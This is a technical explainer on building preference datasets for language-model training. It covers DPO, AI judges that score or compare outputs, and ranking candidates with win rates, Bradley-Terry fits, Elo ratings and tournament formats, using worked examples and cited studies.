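# Building preference datasets from judge comparisons, and how the choice of judge changes the ranking

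## What a preference dataset is and where judges enter

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each paired with two outputs, one marked as better. Developers train language models on this data after the models have learned to predict text and imitate sample answers. The marks come from judges, who can be people or other AI models. A judge either scores the outputs one at a time or compares them. When a prompt has more than two candidate outputs, developers also need a rule for turning the judgments into a ranking and a rule for choosing two outputs from that ranking. The data depend on both rules and on the judge. With a different judge, some outputs marked as better would be marked as worse.

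A preference dataset consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of the tides in three sentences. One candidate explains them correctly in three sentences, another correctly in nine, and the judge prefers the shorter one. The pair records which answer the judge preferred but not why. A model has to infer the reason from thousands of such pairs, and it also picks up whatever else happened to differ between the chosen and rejected outputs. *DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) calls these accidental differences noise and gives the example of writing style in answers to factual questions.

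### What training does with a pair

The usual way to train on pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. In their set-up a model answers each prompt twice and human labellers pick the answer they prefer. DPO then raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. It measures both against a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. For a single pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

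$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ is the rejected output. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of an output under the model being trained and the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the trained model stays to the reference model.

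At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the model away from the reference for longer.

The loss depends only on how the likelihood of the chosen output changes relative to that of the rejected one, so it falls even when the chosen output becomes less likely, as long as the rejected output's likelihood falls more. The formula has no term for how much better the chosen output was, so it treats narrow and decisive wins the same way.

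Rafailov and colleagues also show that the pairs that move the model most are those it still orders contrary to the label, compared with the reference model. They found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. But if the judge was wrong and the labels are reversed, a model that has learned to order the two outputs correctly gets a stronger push in the wrong direction than one that has not.

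The same pairs can train a reward model, a network that gives any output a single number $r$. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, which shrinks as the chosen output's score rises above the rejected one's. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Both this method and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their latent scores. DPO takes less compute. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reinforcement learning with a reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. Average results were similar, with DPO slightly ahead, though the team had not tuned the reward model.

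### Five steps from prompt to pair

Building the dataset takes five steps: collecting prompts, producing candidates, judging them, aggregating the verdicts and selecting a pair. Most of the Tülu 3 data was produced as follows.

1. Prompts. The team reused prompts from its earlier fine-tuning data, added unused ones from the same sources, and wrote extra constraints into some of them.
2. Candidates. For each prompt it drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones, and each wrote an answer. For part of the data, one of the answers came from the Tülu model that was about to undergo the training.
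3. Judging. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. That makes sixteen ratings for a prompt with four answers.
4. Aggregation. The mean of an answer's four ratings became its score.
5. Selection. The answer with the highest mean became the chosen output, and a random draw among the answers with lower means supplied the rejected one.

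The last two steps discard a lot of information. An answer rated 5, 5, 3 and 3 has the same mean as one rated 4 on every aspect, regardless of which aspects received the 3s. If four answers have means of 4.75, 4.5, 4.5 and 2.25, the rejected answer will be the plainly bad one a third of the time. Otherwise it will be one that GPT-4o rated nearly as high as the winner, and the stored pair looks the same in either case.

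The final mixtures held 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Nearly 20,000 of the smaller model's pairs needed no judge to rank the two responses. For these, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt to relax one of its constraints, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response, since it broke the original constraint.

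Another judge may not put the outputs in the same order. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score the pairs in five open preference datasets. In four of them, including the Tülu data, the chosen output scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. The paper treats the remaining pairs as misordered, but a reward model is also a judge and makes errors, so the figure measures disagreement between judges. Some disagreement is inevitable when rejected answers are almost as good as the chosen ones.

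Pipelines of this form are still in use. For *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) had the model in training write all four answers to each prompt, and the open model gpt-oss-120b gave each answer a single score, from 1 to 10 for most prompts. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Filtering by score and length left roughly 150,000 pairs for each of the project's two models. Aggregation can also include factors that no judge assessed. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which also uses four candidates, combines scores from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with the length of the response and the language in which the model reasoned.

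### Scores or comparisons

All of these pipelines use pointwise scores, which the judge gives by reading one output at a time and assigning it a number. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), on making a small model's prose sound less machine-made, built its dataset from pairwise comparisons. The model wrote eight candidates for each of 32 prompts, an AI judge compared each of 382 pairs of candidates twice, and the 307 pairs that received the same verdict both times became preference pairs without a ranking step.

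The argument for comparing answers is that a judge may be able to pick the better of two without being able to score them precisely, for example at 0.81 and 0.86. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) supports this with a public sample of 480 answers, scored by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, as judge and by a stronger one, GPT-5, as reference. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.39. Sood then paired the answers and checked which of the two scored higher. Where the judge's scores differed, its ordering matched the reference 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that AI judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them.

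The correlation of 0.39 and the 73.6% agreement rate may be little more than the same finding on two scales. About 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85, so many pairs tied, and the 73.6% excludes ties. Counting each tie as half a success gives 64.1%, close to the 63% or so that a correlation of 0.39 implies for two normally distributed quantities. The judge also never saw two answers side by side. Its preferences were derived from the same pointwise scores, and most pairs joined answers to different prompts. Sood's sample includes 49 comparisons within a prompt. The judge tied 23 of them and got 22 of the other 26 right, but 18 of those 26 paired an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one, and the judge was right on four of the remaining eight.

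A direct test of the two formats gives better support for pairwise judging. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs in both formats. When scoring outputs from 0 to 100, the judge used only about 20 distinct values and tied 59.8% of the pairs. When comparing them directly, it tied 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices achieve, from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some easy control pairs inflate both figures. The judge could often distinguish outputs that its coarse scores had tied. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference preferred one output. Direct comparison produced a verdict on almost all of these, and 78.5% of those verdicts were right.

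The gain disappeared when the number of candidates rose from two to four. Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini either score four candidates or compare every pair, on 100 prompts. Scoring recovered 26.2% of the possible gain and comparing recovered 12.3%. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. Both samples are small, but scoring did better in each.

Judges are also easier to distract when they compare answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts and 9% of the orderings by score. The judge's first verdict may have been wrong, so a reversal isn't necessarily an error. A second experiment avoided this problem by using answers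 that all followed the same checkable formatting instructions and so should have tied. The scores tied on 85 to 93% of these pairs, but the comparisons tied on only 2 to 7%, even though the judges could declare a tie.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested such forced verdicts with two OpenAI models. When the models scored pairs of answers on a ten-point scale, the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points. When asked to choose, they still named winners, but on many questions with almost no gap in scores, the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

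Other tests do not clearly favour either format. On 100 documents from a summarisation benchmark, *PRISM* (2026) found that rankings from comparisons had a rank correlation 0.077 lower than rankings from scores. Averaging both orders of presentation reduced the gap to 0.052. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall. Many of its judges gave every item the same score, which makes scoring useless, but when a judge did vary its scores, scoring could do clearly better than comparing.

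Pairwise judging takes more computation than scoring candidates individually. Scoring $n$ candidates takes $n$ calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, which is six calls for four candidates and 28 for eight. Each comparison call also includes two outputs instead of one. In Landesberg's test with GPT-4.1-mini, the comparisons used about 479,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and scoring used about 199,000.

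Comparisons also don't measure how good an answer is or how much better it is than another. The best of four bad answers wins its comparisons just as the best of four good ones does. The LLM-jp-4 team dropped most prompts on which even the top answer scored 6 or lower, a filter that requires scores, not just a record of wins. In *RankJudge* (2026), judges scored good conversations and deliberately flawed ones separately. The average gap was more than four points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than one for the three weakest judges, a difference that would not have shown if the judges had only picked winners.

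Most problems with either format arise when candidates are similar in quality. Scores then tend to tie, which leaves the choice to chance, while comparisons produce a winner that may have been chosen for its tone or length. A pipeline that pairs its best-scoring candidate with its worst avoids many of these cases, which is probably one reason pointwise scores remain common even though they are coarse.

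### Outputs, judgments and whole models

Win counts and ratings can rank anything that wins or loses comparisons. Ranking outputs to one prompt supplies preference pairs for training the model that writes the answers. Judgments can also be ranked. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a "meta-judge" assesses judgments of an output and selects a chosen and a rejected one, and the resulting pairs train a model to judge better. When whole models are ranked, each verdict on a pair of their outputs counts towards the models' standings over many prompts. The result is a leaderboard, which contains no chosen or rejected outputs.

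Much of what researchers know about judges comes from ranking whole models, and only part of it applies to training data. In Landesberg's main benchmark, which had 5,000 prompts with four candidates each, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at 0.27 among candidates for the same prompt. The correlations differ because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. Some prompts draw weak answers from every model, and a judge that scores those answers low will correlate well with the reference even if its scores barely distinguish the best answer to a prompt from the others. The judge's picks recovered 21% of the possible gain. In a pilot where all four candidates came from one model, as they do in LLM-jp-4, a weaker judge recovered 2.2%, though on only 24 prompts.

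Some developers rank the models and label every training pair in favour of the stronger model's output. Huang and Goyal tested this on answers from two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. In one dataset a reward model labelled each pair separately, and in the other Gemma's answer was always marked as better. The two sets of labels disagreed on about three pairs in ten. A small Llama 3.2 model began with a win rate of 14.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. Training on the separately labelled pairs raised it to 20.0%, and training on the fixed labels lowered it to 10.3%. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the model scored slightly higher with the fixed labels (14.9% against 13.6%), but a Llama 2 model scored lower with them on both benchmarks. Gemma's answers also contained more emojis than Mistral's, and the models trained on the fixed labels learned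 to use more emojis too.

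## Turning comparisons into scores: win rates, Bradley-Terry and Elo

A judge that compares candidates in pairs produces a record of wins and losses, which a developer must then turn into a ranking. Three methods are common: counting wins, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once, and updating Elo ratings after each comparison. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim et al., 2023) mentions ranking outputs for preference training as one use of Elo. But its tests, like most tests of these methods, rank models that have been compared with their opponents hundreds of times, while two candidates for the same prompt may be compared only once.

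A small example shows how the methods differ. A judge compares three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, in pairs. It judges each pair ten times, and its verdicts vary. A beats B 7–3, B beats C 6–4 and A beats C 8–2.

### Win rates

A candidate's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. A won 15 of its 20 comparisons, so its win rate is 0.75. B's is 0.45 and C's is 0.30.

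Win rates are only comparable if the candidates faced similar opposition. Suppose the judge had compared A with B 30 times and B with C 10 times, but never A with C, and the shares of wins were the same as before. B would have 15 wins in 40 comparisons, a win rate of 0.375, while C would have 4 in 10, or 0.40. C would rank above B despite losing to it 6–4, because three quarters of B's comparisons were against A, the strongest candidate, which C never faced.

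A ranking can also depend on the opponent when a benchmark measures every model against the same one. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of adapting a model to individual users against two opponents, the unadapted model and a set of answers labelled as the user's favourites. On one dataset, two of the methods won 74.4% and 73.4% of comparisons against the unadapted model, but 47.5% and 50.2% against the favourite answers, which reverses their order. The gaps are small enough to be chance, but even with unlimited data, win rates against different opponents can rank methods differently.

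### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model takes the strength of the opposition into account. It gives each candidate $i$ a latent score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))}$$

Equal scores give each candidate an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring candidate about a 73% chance. Reward models use the same formula but compute their scores from the text (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Here each score is a free number, estimated only from the candidate's record. Ernst Zermelo proposed the model for chess in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

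Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed record most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of the record is

$$L(s)=\prod_{i\neq j} P(i \text{ beats } j)^{w_{ij}}$$

This quantity is the likelihood. In the example, it is highest when A leads B by about 0.89 and B leads C by about 0.44. Those scores make the record about 19 times as probable as three equal scores would. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. Software therefore fixes one value by convention, often by setting the average score to zero.

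| Candidate | Wins in 20 | Win rate | Fitted score | On the Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1629 |
| B | 9 | 0.45 | −0.15 | 1474 |
| C | 6 | 0.30 | −0.59 | 1397 |

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts each score by multiplying it by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding 1500. The last column uses this conversion, which makes the gaps about 155 and 77 points.

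The fitted scores imply that A beats B 71% of the time, B beats C 61% and A beats C 79%, close to the observed 70%, 60% and 80%. The fit is close because the judge's verdicts nearly satisfy the model's main assumption, that odds multiply. Multiplying A's observed odds against B (7 to 3) by B's against C (6 to 4) gives 3.5 to 1, near the observed 4 to 1 for A against C.

For a given schedule of comparisons, the fitted scores depend only on each candidate's total wins, a less obvious property that Hamilton and colleagues also discuss. Suppose A and B had split their comparisons 5–5, A had beaten C 10–0, and C had beaten B 6–4. The totals would still be 15, 9 and 6, so the scores would be the same as in the table, with B above C even though C beat B. To notice the problem, a developer has to compare the model's predictions with the results for each pair. If the judge's preferences form a cycle,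 no set of scores can reproduce them.

Counting wins is enough to rank the candidates when every pair is compared equally often. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) notes that the best fit makes every candidate's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. When comparisons are balanced in this way, the higher-scored of two candidates has a better chance against every shared opponent and a better than even chance against the other candidate. It therefore has more expected wins, and so more actual wins. The fitted scores must then rank the candidates in the same order as their win rates, and the fit adds only the size of the gaps.

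When the schedule is uneven, win rates and Bradley-Terry scores can rank the models differently. In the version where A and C never met, the fitted gaps are 0.85 and 0.41, which puts B back above C. The model also estimates that A would beat C 78% of the time, although the judge never compared them. That estimate depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply.

Zermelo's method for finding the scores still works. It gives each candidate a strength, which is the exponential of its score, and starts every strength at 1. Each round replaces a candidate's strength with its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents. Each opponent adds to that sum the number of comparisons between the two candidates, divided by the total of their current strengths. In the example, A's strength relative to B's is 1.67 after one round, 2.02 after two and 2.22 after three, and it eventually converges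 to 2.43. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that the method always converges to the answer if a finite one exists, but can be slow. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) offers a faster alternative, which is useful for ranking many models but makes little difference with four candidates.

### Elo ratings and the order of comparisons

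The Elo system uses the same curve but processes the comparisons one at a time. Every candidate starts with the same rating, often 1500. Before each comparison, the system calculates the expected score of a candidate with rating $R$ against an opponent with rating $R_o$:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_o-R)/400}}$$

Afterwards it updates the rating:

$$R'=R+K(S-E)$$

$S$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and, in many systems, 0.5 for a tie. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. On this scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning and a 200-point lead to 76%, as *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

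The K-factor, $K$, sets how far one result can move a rating. Chess commonly uses 16 for masters and 32 for novices. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, uses 4.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons because each update starts from the current ratings. Suppose two candidates start at 1500 with $K=32$ and each beats the other once. After the first comparison, the winner has 1516 and the loser 1484. The loser's expected score is then 0.454, so it gains about 17.5 points when it wins the second comparison, more than the 16 it lost. It ends at about 1501.5 and the first winner at about 1498.5, a gap of 3 points between candidates with identical records.

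The order of comparisons can change Elo ratings more when the record is longer. In the ten comparisons between A and B, A finishes 43 Elo points ahead if its seven wins come first and 127 points ahead if its three losses come first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the same ten verdicts gives a gap of 147 points regardless of their order.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, explain where the difference comes from. Each Elo update uses one comparison to move the ratings a step towards higher Bradley-Terry likelihood, and $K$ controls the step size. A full fit uses all the comparisons together and adjusts the scores until the likelihood stops rising. Elo normally makes one pass through the data, so the most recent comparisons have more influence on the final ratings.

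Elo's running score suits chess, where players improve and decline and recent games should count for more. The score never converges, which Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* as both a benefit and a drawback. When ranking candidate answers to a prompt, it is only a drawback, because a written answer does not change between comparisons.

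One remedy is to shuffle the comparisons many times, calculate Elo ratings for each order and average them. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* does this to rank items. The average no longer depends on any one order, but it still depends on $K$ and the starting rating. In the A–B record, the order most favourable to A puts it 127 points ahead, so no average over shuffles can reach the fitted lead of 147. Ten comparisons with $K=32$ are too few to move the ratings that far from their equal start.

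The other remedy is to fit all the comparisons at once. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a Bradley-Terry fit alongside Elo for this reason. MedArena also reports both. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the company's public leaderboards, fits a Bradley-Terry model and reweights the data for models with fewer comparisons.

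The scores on such leaderboards often look like Elo ratings, but they aren't computed by updating ratings after each game. They can also use a different scale. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe multiplying the fitted scores by 400 and adding 1,000. For scores like those in the table, this would put A 356 points ahead of B instead of 155. The order would stay the same, but a 400-point lead would no longer mean odds of ten to one.

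### Tests of the ranking methods

*Elo Uncovered* used simulation to test how much the order of results affects Elo ratings. Boubdir and colleagues generated 1,000 results between two models and calculated the ratings using from one to 10,000 shuffles. The ratings were stable when one model had at least a 60% chance of winning. When the chance was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing in a single sequence and settled only with about 100 shuffles or more, which is the minimum the paper recommends.

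Averaging Elo ratings over shuffled match orders did not always rank three models correctly. In one simulation, A beat B 75% of the time, B beat C 51% of the time, and A never met C. With $K=1$, the average ratings over 100 shuffles were 1496 for A, 1343 for B and 1361 for C, which wrongly put C above B. With $K=16$, the average gave the right order, though B led C by only 8 points.

The paper attributes the error at $K=1$ to slow updates. When $K$ is very small, ratings stay close together and every expected score stays near one half, so a rating is roughly a count of wins minus losses. B then ranks lower because it faced A, as in the win-rate example. A larger $K$ adjusts for opponents' strength sooner, but each result also changes the ratings more. In another simulation, A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time, yet a single sequence with $K=16$ put B 41 points above A.

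Chance may explain some of these errors. A model with a 51% chance of winning each comparison will lose the majority of 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time, and ranking it lower then correctly reflects the recorded results. In the 2024 version of the paper, Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. Ratings for two Claude models with a 59–41 split barely depended on the settings, while ratings for two GPT-4 versions with a 51–49 split were volatile when the comparisons were processed in a single order and steadier after 100 shuffles.

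Averaging and fitting usually give similar results when there is plenty of data. Liu and colleagues compared them on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes, cast by 42 people on 20 models, or about 23 votes per pair of models. They averaged Elo over 1,000 shuffles and also fitted all the votes at once, a method they call m-ELO. The two methods predicted votes almost equally well, with a mean squared error of 0.1238 for averaged Elo and 0.1234 for m-ELO. The rankings differed mainly among models of similar strength. For example, the votes between Koala-13B and Vicuna-7B were even, and both had beaten stronger models equally often, but Vicuna had lost less often to both stronger and weaker models. m-ELO ranked Vicuna higher, while averaged Elo ranked Koala higher, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Koala's many wins over weak models. Their full method, am-ELO, also estimates how reliable each voter is.

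Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared Elo, Bradley-Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 comparisons among 57 models, with each model appearing in between 954 and 30,416 of them. The SLAM set had 2,858 comparisons among 11 models, with each model appearing in between 501 and 529. Glicko extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move from model to model, usually towards the winner of a comparison, and the models they visit most rank highest.

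The first measure was how often a ranking placed models A, B and C in that order when A had beaten B and B had beaten C. The second was an F1 score for how well a method trained on three quarters of the data predicted the number of times each model won in the rest, where 1 means the predictions were all correct. The study also calculated each ranking's correlation with a ranking by win rate.

| Method | Orders preserved: Arena | Orders preserved: SLAM | F1: Arena | F1: SLAM | Correlation with win rate: Arena | Correlation with win rate: SLAM |
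|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others. SLAM is the closer parallel to a prompt's candidates because it has a small, fixed set of competitors that are compared evenly. The choice of method matters little there, since all four predict about equally well and all but Elo correlate almost perfectly with the win rate. The percentages of preserved orders are consistent with a total of 120 triples, which would put the best and worst methods only six triples apart.

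In the study, Bradley-Terry predicted the Arena votes worse than Elo. This is hard to explain, because the two use the same curve and made nearly identical predictions in the tests by Liu and colleagues. The paper's explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fit overestimates models that win most of their comparisons, such as GPT-4 Turbo. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit reproduces every model's total wins in the data used to fit it, so it can't overestimate a model's overall record there. Differences in the implementation or in the treatment of ties could also be responsible.

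The evidence that shuffling cannot stabilise Elo is also puzzling. With $K=25$, two runs of 10,000 shuffles ranked two SLAM models in opposite orders, with a gap of about 13 points each time. Averaging over 10,000 shuffles should make random variation a hundred times smaller, so plain averages should have agreed to within a point or two. The runs may have combined the shuffles in some other way. This result is weak evidence against averaging, but Elo's dependence on $K$ is still a good reason to prefer a Bradley-Terry fit.

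### Few candidates and few comparisons

An undefeated candidate has no finite Bradley-Terry score. If A had won all 20 of its comparisons, raising its score would always make that record a little more probable, so no finite score would fit best. Leaderboards have enough data to avoid this problem, but it is routine when a prompt has only a few candidates. Fang and colleagues give the general condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. Finite scores exist only if, however you divide the candidates into two groups, at least one candidate in each group has beaten a candidate in the other.

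Many small tournaments fail this test. If a judge compares each pair of four candidates once, without ties, and its verdicts are consistent, one candidate wins three times, one twice, one once and one never. None of the gaps between their scores has a finite estimate. With one verdict per pair, finite scores exist only if the judge's verdicts form a cycle through all the candidates. The win counts still give a clear order, so a developer who only wants the best and worst candidates can pick them by win count and skip the fit.

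A developer who also wants the size of the gaps has to regularize the fit by adding a penalty for extreme scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* subtracts 0.01 times the sum of the squared scores from the log-likelihood. The penalty keeps the scores finite, but with little data it also largely determines them. If A beat B in the only comparison, a penalty of 0.01 puts A about 584 Elo points ahead, and a penalty of 0.1 puts it about 284 points ahead. Sequential Elo with $K=32$ would put it 32 points ahead. A rule that keeps only training pairs with a wide gap would accept or reject this pair depending on a setting unrelated to the judge.

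Another problem arises when no comparisons link one group of candidates to another. Suppose the judge compares A with B and C with D, but never compares across the two pairs. The results then don't show whether A is better than C, and any fitted chance of A beating C is, in Butler and Whelan's term, arbitrary. Elo and regularized fits still produce a full ranking, because they place both groups around the same average. If A and C each won 7–3, they get equal scores, even if C and D are both far better than A. The pairs therefore have to be chosen with this in mind before any scores are calculated.

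The basic model has only wins and losses, so ties need a rule too. The usual rule counts a tie as half a win for each side, as the fact-checking benchmark does. Butler and Whelan note that this breaks the model's statistical assumptions but can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths. It can also make it possible to fit the model when a candidate is otherwise undefeated, because a tie gives that candidate half a loss.

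Dropping ties instead of counting them as half-wins can change the gap considerably. Suppose B and C are the only candidates, and B beat C three times, lost once and tied six times. With half-wins the record is 6–4, which puts them 70 Elo points apart. Without the ties it is 3–1, which puts them 191 points apart. Roger Davidson's 1970 model treats a tie as a separate outcome that is most likely between equal candidates. It also gives a gap of 191 points here, because a single extra parameter accounts for all the ties. When there are more candidates, all pairs share that parameter, so a pair that ties unusually often is drawn closer together.

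AI judges sometimes pick a different winner when the two outputs swap places, which creates another kind of tie. The project on machine-sounding prose described earlier discarded these pairs. Counting them as half a win for each output keeps the evidence that the judge could not reliably separate the two.

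## Which comparisons to make: tournament formats and their cost

The number of comparisons needed to cover every pair of candidates grows quickly, from 28 for eight candidates to 120 for sixteen. Showing each pair to the judge in both orders, so that neither output gains from its position, doubles the number of calls. For 100,000 prompts with eight candidates each, this comes to 5.6 million calls to the judge, compared with 800,000 for scoring each candidate once.

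Tournament formats borrowed from sport reduce the number of comparisons by skipping some pairs. They differ in which part of the ranking they leave uncertain. This matters for training data because a preference pair needs a reliably low-ranked output as well as a good one.

### How the formats work

A round-robin compares every candidate with every other and ranks them by number of wins. The bottom of the ranking therefore rests on as many comparisons per candidate as the top. With eight candidates, one wrong verdict takes away one of a candidate's seven possible wins. The comparisons can all run at once because none depends on the result of another.

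Comparing every candidate with a single output, the anchor, takes far fewer comparisons, only $n-1$. In *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the anchor by always choosing its most probable next token, and writes the other candidates with some randomness. The judge sees each candidate beside the anchor and scores both. These scores determine the ranking, with the anchor ranked by its average score. This method shows which candidates are better than the anchor, but it is worse at separating two candidates that both beat the anchor, because the judge never sees them together. If the judge only named winners, the result would be two unordered groups.

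Single elimination, or a knockout, pairs up the candidates, drops the losers and repeats until one is left. Each match removes one candidate, so this also takes $n-1$ matches. The order below the winner is rough. With eight candidates and a random draw, the second-best has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and going out there. The winner may not be the best candidate either. If the judge picks the better output 80% of the time, the best candidate wins all three of its matches 51% of the time.

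Seeding makes the results depend less on the luck of the draw. Zhang and colleagues first rank the candidates by comparing each one with the anchor, then build the bracket so that the highest seed meets the lowest. This tends to keep strong candidates apart until the later rounds. A candidate's final rank depends on the round in which it was eliminated, and average scores break ties. The seeding stage doubles the number of comparisons to $2n-2$.

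In double elimination, a candidate is eliminated only after two losses. Candidates that lose once move to a losers' bracket and can still win the tournament. This protects a good candidate from one bad verdict or one unlucky pairing. The format takes $2n-2$ or $2n-1$ matches for $n$ candidates.

In a Swiss tournament, all $n$ candidates play every round, and there are usually about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Each round pairs candidates with the same record where possible. Eight candidates play three rounds of four matches, or 12 matches in total. The Buchholz score breaks ties between candidates with equal wins by adding up the wins of each candidate's opponents and ranking the higher total first.

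### Finding the bottom as well as the top

A developer who uses the winner of a knockout as the chosen output still needs a rejected one. Suppose there are eight candidates, the draw is random and the judge never makes a mistake. Four candidates lose in the first round, and the worst is always among them. A random pick from these four is the worst candidate 25% of the time and comes from the better half of the field 21% of the time. Double elimination narrows the choice to the two candidates that lose their first two matches. One of them is always the worst, and a random pick comes from the better half only 1.4% of the time.

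After an ordinary knockout among eight candidates, three extra matches would be enough to find the worst one. The four first-round losers play a second knockout in which the loser of each match advances, and the last one left is the worst. Finding both the best and the worst candidate this way takes 10 matches, compared with 28 in a round-robin.

A Swiss tournament does nearly the same in 12 matches and also sorts the candidates in the middle. After three rounds without ties, exactly one of the eight candidates has three wins and exactly one has three losses. With a perfect judge, these are the best and worst candidates. With a judge that is right 80% of the time, the best candidate finishes with three wins 51% of the time, as in a knockout, and the worst finishes with three losses equally often. Three rounds don't show how far apart they are, though, because a candidate with only wins or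 only losses has no finite Bradley-Terry score.

### Training with five formats

*ArenaRL* tests how the tournament format affects a trained model, although it doesn't use preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan journeys with tools such as map search and train timetables. The model made eight attempts at each request. Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, compared the attempts two at a time, in both orders, reading the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answers.

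A tournament turned these verdicts into ranks, which became reinforcement learning rewards spaced equally from 1 for first place to 0 for last. No pairs of chosen and rejected outputs were stored. Because all eight ranks affected the training, a format that ordered the middle candidates badly could do harm here that it wouldn't do in a dataset built from only the top and bottom candidates.

Two AI judges compared the trained model's work on 250 test requests with a reference from a strong proprietary model. Before reinforcement learning, the win rate was 16.4%, averaged across the two judges and excluding ties.

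| Format | Comparisons | With eight candidates | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | $n-1$ | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | $(n/2)\log_2 n$ | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | $2n-2$ | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | $2n-2$ | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | $n(n-1)/2$ | 28 | 32.9% |

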